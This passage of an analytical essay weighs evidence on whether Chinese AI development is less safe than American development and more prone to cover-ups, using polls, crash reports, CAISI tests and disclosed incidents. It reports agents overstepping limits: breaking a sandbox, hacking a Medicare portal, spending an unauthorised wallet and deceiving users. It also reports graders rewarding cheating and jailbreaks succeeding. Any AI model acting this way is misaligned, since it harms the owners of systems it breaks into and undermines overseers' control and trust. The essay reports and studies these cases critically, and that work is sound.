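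Company publications matter more for Drexel and Kelley's claim about accidents. In 2024 Concordia AI called corporate practice largely a black box. Zhipu and DeepSeek described how they trained their models to follow human intentions and avoid harmful content, but reported no tests for more extreme dangers. DeepSeek's V2 paper mentioned no safety benchmark. Ant Group, a financial technology company, said nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics, a figure outsiders could not verify.

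Labenz counted five of ten Chinese companies publishing safety evaluations by the summer of 2026, which is real progress from 2024. Chinese developers have a worse record on keeping promises. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers pledged to publish frameworks setting out which levels of risk would make them act. Zhipu signed then, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later, but according to Labenz the Chinese signatories never published their frameworks. His best guess is that both companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that wrote its own would be overstepping. He adds that Anthropic has dropped firm commitments from its own safety policy. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed a domestic version of the commitments. Concordia AI's newsletters from the autumn of 2026 also mention a new safety department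 at ByteDance and a staged release of the model GLM-5.3.

If Labenz is right, the missing frameworks are less damning, but the industry waits for instructions. Drexel and Kelley worried about this kind of dependence, because a safety culture needs people who act on problems before anyone above them asks.

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from Concordia AI, which exists to promote AI safety in China and so has reason to show that the field is growing and that foreigners should engage with it. Concordia describes itself as independent of any government or political group, but it advises on Chinese AI policy, and it disclosed in the 2024 report that it had taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It also wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the institutions whose papers it counts. Still, it publishes its list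 of papers, so sceptics can check the selection, and it has been frank about how little companies disclosed.

### What the polls measure

Drexel and Kelley's evidence for techno-optimism was the 2022 Ipsos poll, in which China ranked first. People in China remain very positive. In the 2026 edition, 70% of Malaysians agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Malay Mail (2026) reports a higher share in China. Ipsos (2026) found that 77% of people in China expected more use of AI to improve the economy, compared with 65% in India. Opinion elsewhere has become slightly less positive, with the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks falling in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026.

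These answers are weak evidence of how the people who build or regulate AI behave. An engineer deciding whether to delay a release has to consider test results, a rival's upcoming launch and the boss's reaction, and a regulator faces different pressures. Ipsos did not sample either group separately or ask about these pressures. Public optimism may also reflect confidence that the government keeps dangerous products off the market, in which case it would be a poor sign of carelessness.

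According to the same Ipsos survey, half of AI users in China do not check the AI's work. This is closer to the evidence Drexel and Kelley needed, because it is a habit and not just an opinion. It could well contribute to accidents in offices or hospitals, but it concerns people who use AI, not those who build it.

Chinese polls on the larger dangers of AI are of poor quality. In March 2024, a poll by the state-backed news outlet The Paper found that 63% of respondents thought continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and Concordia AI could not tell what they took "loss of control" to mean.

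Even if most people are still hopeful, their hope is no longer "boundless". Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (2026), describes a sharp rise in fear of unemployment among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as he can tell, senior officials. In early 2024 he asked about a dozen people who inform Chinese AI regulation and company policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade, and they put jobs sixth. When he repeated the survey in early 2026, jobs came second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, but the change matches what he sees in official documents and state media.

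Sheehan's explanation for the earlier calm resembles Drexel and Kelley's remark that technology arrived as people escaped poverty. Between 1980 and 2020, China's output per person grew 25-fold, and people learned that disruption usually led to a better job. After the COVID-19 lockdowns ended, the recovery many expected did not fully reach ordinary wage earners. Then, in 2024, a Wuhan taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers with robotaxis. The argument spread online and grew after a robotaxi hit a pedestrian. Several influential people in policy independently told Sheehan that the affair had changed how officials thought about AI and jobs.

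This is some evidence against the claim that a censored public cannot press for change. Sheehan points out that a government that watches the internet so closely quickly learns what makes people angry. Officials have since called for assessments of AI's effect on employment, and a Beijing arbitrator ruled that a company may not dismiss someone merely because AI can do the job. But Sheehan had heard that drivers paralysed the robotaxi service by repeatedly booking and cancelling rides, and he could find no trace of this online. The story may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed posts about it. A state newspaper has since told online platforms to stop stoking anxiety about AI, which is closer to the behaviour Drexel and Kelley described.

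Fear of unemployment is also different from fear of accidents. Sheehan's list of risks included catastrophic ones, but his respondents placed jobs and misinformation far ahead of everything else. People can worry a great deal about losing work to a machine without asking whether anyone has tested it properly. The new anxiety therefore weakens Drexel and Kelley's description of Chinese society more than it does their prediction about accidents.

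### Who uses the story about China

Some critics object mainly to how Americans use the belief that China is careless about AI safety. Tse, who founded Concordia AI, wrote that the belief offers "cover for a reckless race to the bottom" in the United States. As evidence that China does take safety seriously, he cited its national emergency plan, which now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, and the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. The removals show that regulators enforce some rules, but they would be stronger evidence of attention to safety if Tse had said how many of the products were dangerous and how many had simply failed to register.

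Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes another part of the American account. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a September 2025 article for The Wire China, he called the story of an escalating race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks) powerful but misleading. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, adds to the case. China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would need. American companies have cited China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors. OpenAI mentioned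 China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, so the ambition is not purely American. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more cautious, writing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

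Drexel and Kelley's argument holds up fairly well against this criticism because they had set superintelligence aside. They worried about a rush to lead in AI generally, and a government that wants AI in every industry as soon as possible could cause the accidents they feared without ever aiming at AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point is a stronger objection to Drexel's later advice that America should extend its lead as far as it can. If China is not racing in the way Americans imagine, an American rush adds danger without countering a Chinese one.

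It may also weaken advocates of AI safety in China, whom Kelley thought too few. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the Trump administration had published its AI plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

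## Accidents, cover-ups and model safety tests since 2023

Drexel and Kelley's essay was partly a prediction, and events since May 2023 offer some evidence about it. Their claim that accidents are more likely in China is broader than the claim that Chinese developers build weaker safeguards. The number of accidents also depends on how powerful a country's AI systems are, how widely it uses them and how important their tasks are.

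Anyone with access to the models can compare safeguards by running the same tests on Chinese and American systems. Comparing accident rates is much harder because it takes a count of accidents in each country, including unpublished ones, and a measure of how much people there use AI. Supporting the claim that Beijing would handle an accident worse requires a case that embarrassed Chinese officials, with the dates when they learned of it and when they told the public.

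### Tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a direct comparison of safeguards titled *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

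CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, these hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to get round the models' safety training, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

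CAISI is not a neutral party. Donald Trump's AI plan directs it to assess "adversary" systems, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Using a jailbreaking technique that American companies already knew how to block would also make American models look safer, but it would not explain why DeepSeek had failed to block such a common technique. The results are good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker than those of its leading American rivals in 2025, and they fit with how little DeepSeek had published about safety testing.

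CAISI's results are weaker evidence about China as a whole, since it tested only one Chinese company. DeepSeek's best model was also less capable overall. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks, and a less capable model may be worse at telling its user's instructions from an attacker's. If so, some of the gap in safeguards should close as Chinese models improve, whatever happens to safety culture.

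DeepSeek's popularity abroad complicates the argument in a way the 2023 essay did not explore. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and NIST reports that downloads of them rose by nearly 1,000% after January 2025. An agent built on one of these models could therefore cause an accident in Brazil or Germany. Chinese carelessness might be partly to blame, but Beijing would have little power to hide what had happened. Drexel and Kelley's claims about carelessness and cover-ups would then apply to different governments.

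Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the American organisation Frontier Security found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox during cybersecurity testing. A sandbox is a sealed-off environment meant to keep a model away from real systems. OpenAI's models had done something similar, with worse consequences, when they broke into Hugging Face. The Kimi case suggests that Chinese models share the problem, but it doesn't show that their problem is worse. Thorbecke also mentions a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, which warned that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy".

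### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

On the evening of 29 March 2025, three students were driving a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, from Hubei to Anhui for a public-sector job exam the next day. The car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it reached roadworks that diverted traffic into the opposite carriageway. In *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* ("Three questions about the terrible Xiaomi SU7 crash", 2025), a Chinese newspaper reconstructed the crash.

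The system gave a warning and began to brake about 64 metres, or two seconds at that speed, from the obstacle. The car's separate emergency braking did not activate. The driver took over less than a second after the warning, and about a second later the car hit a concrete post at 97 km/h and caught fire. All three students died, and the doors may have been impossible to open from the inside.

Driver assistance was involved, as Xiaomi said on 1 April, according to Yicai's *Xiaomi's Stock Slides After Chinese Tech Giant Shares Initial Details*. It is harder to say how far it caused the deaths. The system detected the obstacle but left a driver who had not been steering almost no time to react. The fire was a separate problem. Zhu Xichan, an expert the newspaper interviewed, said that any lithium battery with a liquid electrolyte can short-circuit and ignite when crushed, and that other makers'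 cars would have fared no better.

The Chinese press and public discussed the crash openly. The victims' relatives posted questions online, and the newspaper asked whether the driver assistance had reacted in time and whether the doors had locked. The financial news service Yicai reported the relatives' demands in Huang (2025), *Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash*. Drexel and Kelley had expected that an accident like the Wenzhou train collision would be less likely to become public under Xi, and in this case they were wrong. But the crash may have been an exception. Semafor's *China dials back robocar ambitions after deadly crash* (2025), summarising reporting by The New York Times, states that news of it got past the censors, unlike news of previous incidents.

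Within three weeks, the industry ministry told carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" for systems that a driver must supervise, Caixin Global (2025) reported. It also required them to test software updates rigorously and seek official approval. By July, regulators were finalising stricter safety standards for driver assistance, according to OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025). In September, the market regulator announced a recall of about 117,000 SU7s over problems with their assisted driving, according to a later Caixin Global (2025) article.

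Beijing also scaled back a much bigger plan to have carmakers widely selling "level 3" cars, in which drivers can take their eyes off the road, to the public by 2025. According to Semafor, some companies had started mass production before getting approval. After the crash, and after tests in which only American-made Teslas met the safety requirements, regulators limited approvals to two companies in restricted areas.

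This is close to what Drexel and Kelley said happens in the United States, where an accident fills the news and tighter rules follow. Buyers may also have reacted. Orders for the SU7 fell by 55% from March to April, but Deutsche Bank analysts cited by Fortune (2025) gave the crash as only one of several reasons. Customers were also angry about what they called false advertising of a more expensive version.

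Other parts of the story support the essay. There was a national target, and companies built cars before regulators had approved them, which looks very much like the haste the essay described. The test results also suggest that Chinese carmakers had put too little work into safety, at least by their own regulators' standard.

The crash is weaker evidence about cover-ups, because most of the blame fell on a private company and no official had to admit to having ignored a warning. Shen reports in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that the city of Tongling set up an investigation team, but any published result is hard to find. A harder test would be a failure in a system that a ministry had ordered or a local Party secretary had promoted.

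### OpenAI's incidents and the Medicare breach

American AI companies have had accidents of their own, and have been slow to report some of them. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents doing things nobody had authorised, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

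On 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to finish a task. Its written reasoning included a question about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September. Another agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader, an AI model that scores other models' work, marked some of that agent's answers as correct.

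Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has argued that grading of this kind may help explain the Hugging Face break-in. When a grader misses a model's cheating, it rewards the result, and training then makes cheating more likely. This could happen in any country, even if its engineers don't fear their government and aren't especially enthusiastic about technology. If Bengio is right, some of the most important causes of AI accidents have little to do with those Drexel and Kelley listed.

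Some of OpenAI's disclosures came after outsiders had exposed an incident. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It published its first six reports under those rules within two weeks, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

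The breach of an Australian government website shows the delays in more detail because the government later released its correspondence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data.

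OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a search of billions of old training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least four weeks after learning of it. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff noticed it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

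OpenAI first failed to notice what its agent had done and then took weeks to tell the victim, and the Australian government added delays of its own. Fear of an authoritarian superior can't explain any of this. Drexel and Kelley had acknowledged that the United States also ran a high risk of damaging failures, so the incidents themselves don't contradict them. But the incidents show that a company in a democracy can leave a foreign government uninformed for months.

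The aftermath fits the essay better. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. A minister released almost 100 pages of emails and messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also announced a new regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government has not released its full review of the incident, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Still, Australians learned enough to argue about who was at fault, and it is difficult to imagine a Chinese legislator forcing a ministry to publish its emails about a failure.

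### Why the number of known accidents misleads

It would be tempting to compare OpenAI's 19 cases with the much smaller number of known Chinese ones and conclude that American AI is more dangerous. The trouble is that the public only sees some of the accidents that happen. Roughly:

known accidents = amount of use × accidents per unit of use × share noticed × share published

Only the second term on the right measures how safe the systems are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American agents do ten times as much risky work as Chinese agents, and that both have the same accident rate and the same chance of someone noticing an accident. American companies publish half of the accidents they notice, and Chinese companies publish a twentieth. The American list would then be 100 times as long. For every 19 American cases we would expect about 0.2 Chinese ones, so the Chinese list would probably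 be empty even though the systems were equally safe.

The share of incidents a company notices matters as much as the share it publishes. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old records, and a company that never checked would appear to have had fewer incidents. Agents can make incidents harder to notice by hiding what they do. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone.

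Some people in the Chinese industry think lower exposure explains the difference. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", but acknowledged the need for balance. If he is right, China's short list offers little reassurance. His suggestion is also an example of the attitude Drexel and Kelley worried about in a country that feels behind.

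Thorbecke, who reported Xu's remarks, thinks exposure is rising quickly. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, its companies are investing heavily in agents, and people with no technical training rushed to try an agent called OpenClaw. She expects more worrying behaviour from Chinese systems soon. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress towards AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

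Chinese AI companies are also growing fast. In June 2026, DeepSeek was hoping to at least double the size of every department, and Zhipu planned to spend the money from its stock market listing on developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). The article also cites experts who told Wired that competition without cooperation could bring cybersecurity disasters for both China and the US. One of them, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". Drexel and Kelley had also opened their Foreign Affairs essay with Chernobyl, but they used it to argue that China was especially dangerous, while these experts blamed the rivalry between the two countries.

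Censorship will probably hide some kinds of AI accident better than others. The researchers who exposed the wiki episode rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. If Chinese agents broke into foreign websites, they would leave similar traces on computers that Beijing does not control. As more people use Chinese agents abroad, an absence of such traces would be modest evidence that the agents behave well. A failure inside a Chinese hospital or power company would be far easier to conceal, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from a lack of reports.

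### Emergency plans and the incident channel

China has begun to prepare for AI emergencies. It has the national emergency plan that Tse cited, and in September 2026 it released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Thorbecke, the framework warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether the trend could exceed human control. The framework also appeared in English, which she takes as a sign that the government was aiming at Western readers.

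These documents show that officials consider an AI emergency possible, which Drexel and Kelley did not give them credit for in 2023. But a plan doesn't guarantee a good response, and neither did the reforms after SARS. In an AI accident, engineers at the company involved would probably be the first to know. The emergency plan would help only if they reported the problem quickly and officials passed it on, so legal protection for those engineers would be better evidence of China's readiness than another edition of the framework.

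A summit between Trump and Xi also led China and the United States to agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Thorbecke doubts that it will do much. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line. She adds that such a channel is used only after something has gone wrong, and she would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly. Still, if Beijing used the channel to report a serious Chinese accident before foreigners discovered it, that would be the strongest evidence yet against Drexel and Kelley's claim about cover-ups.
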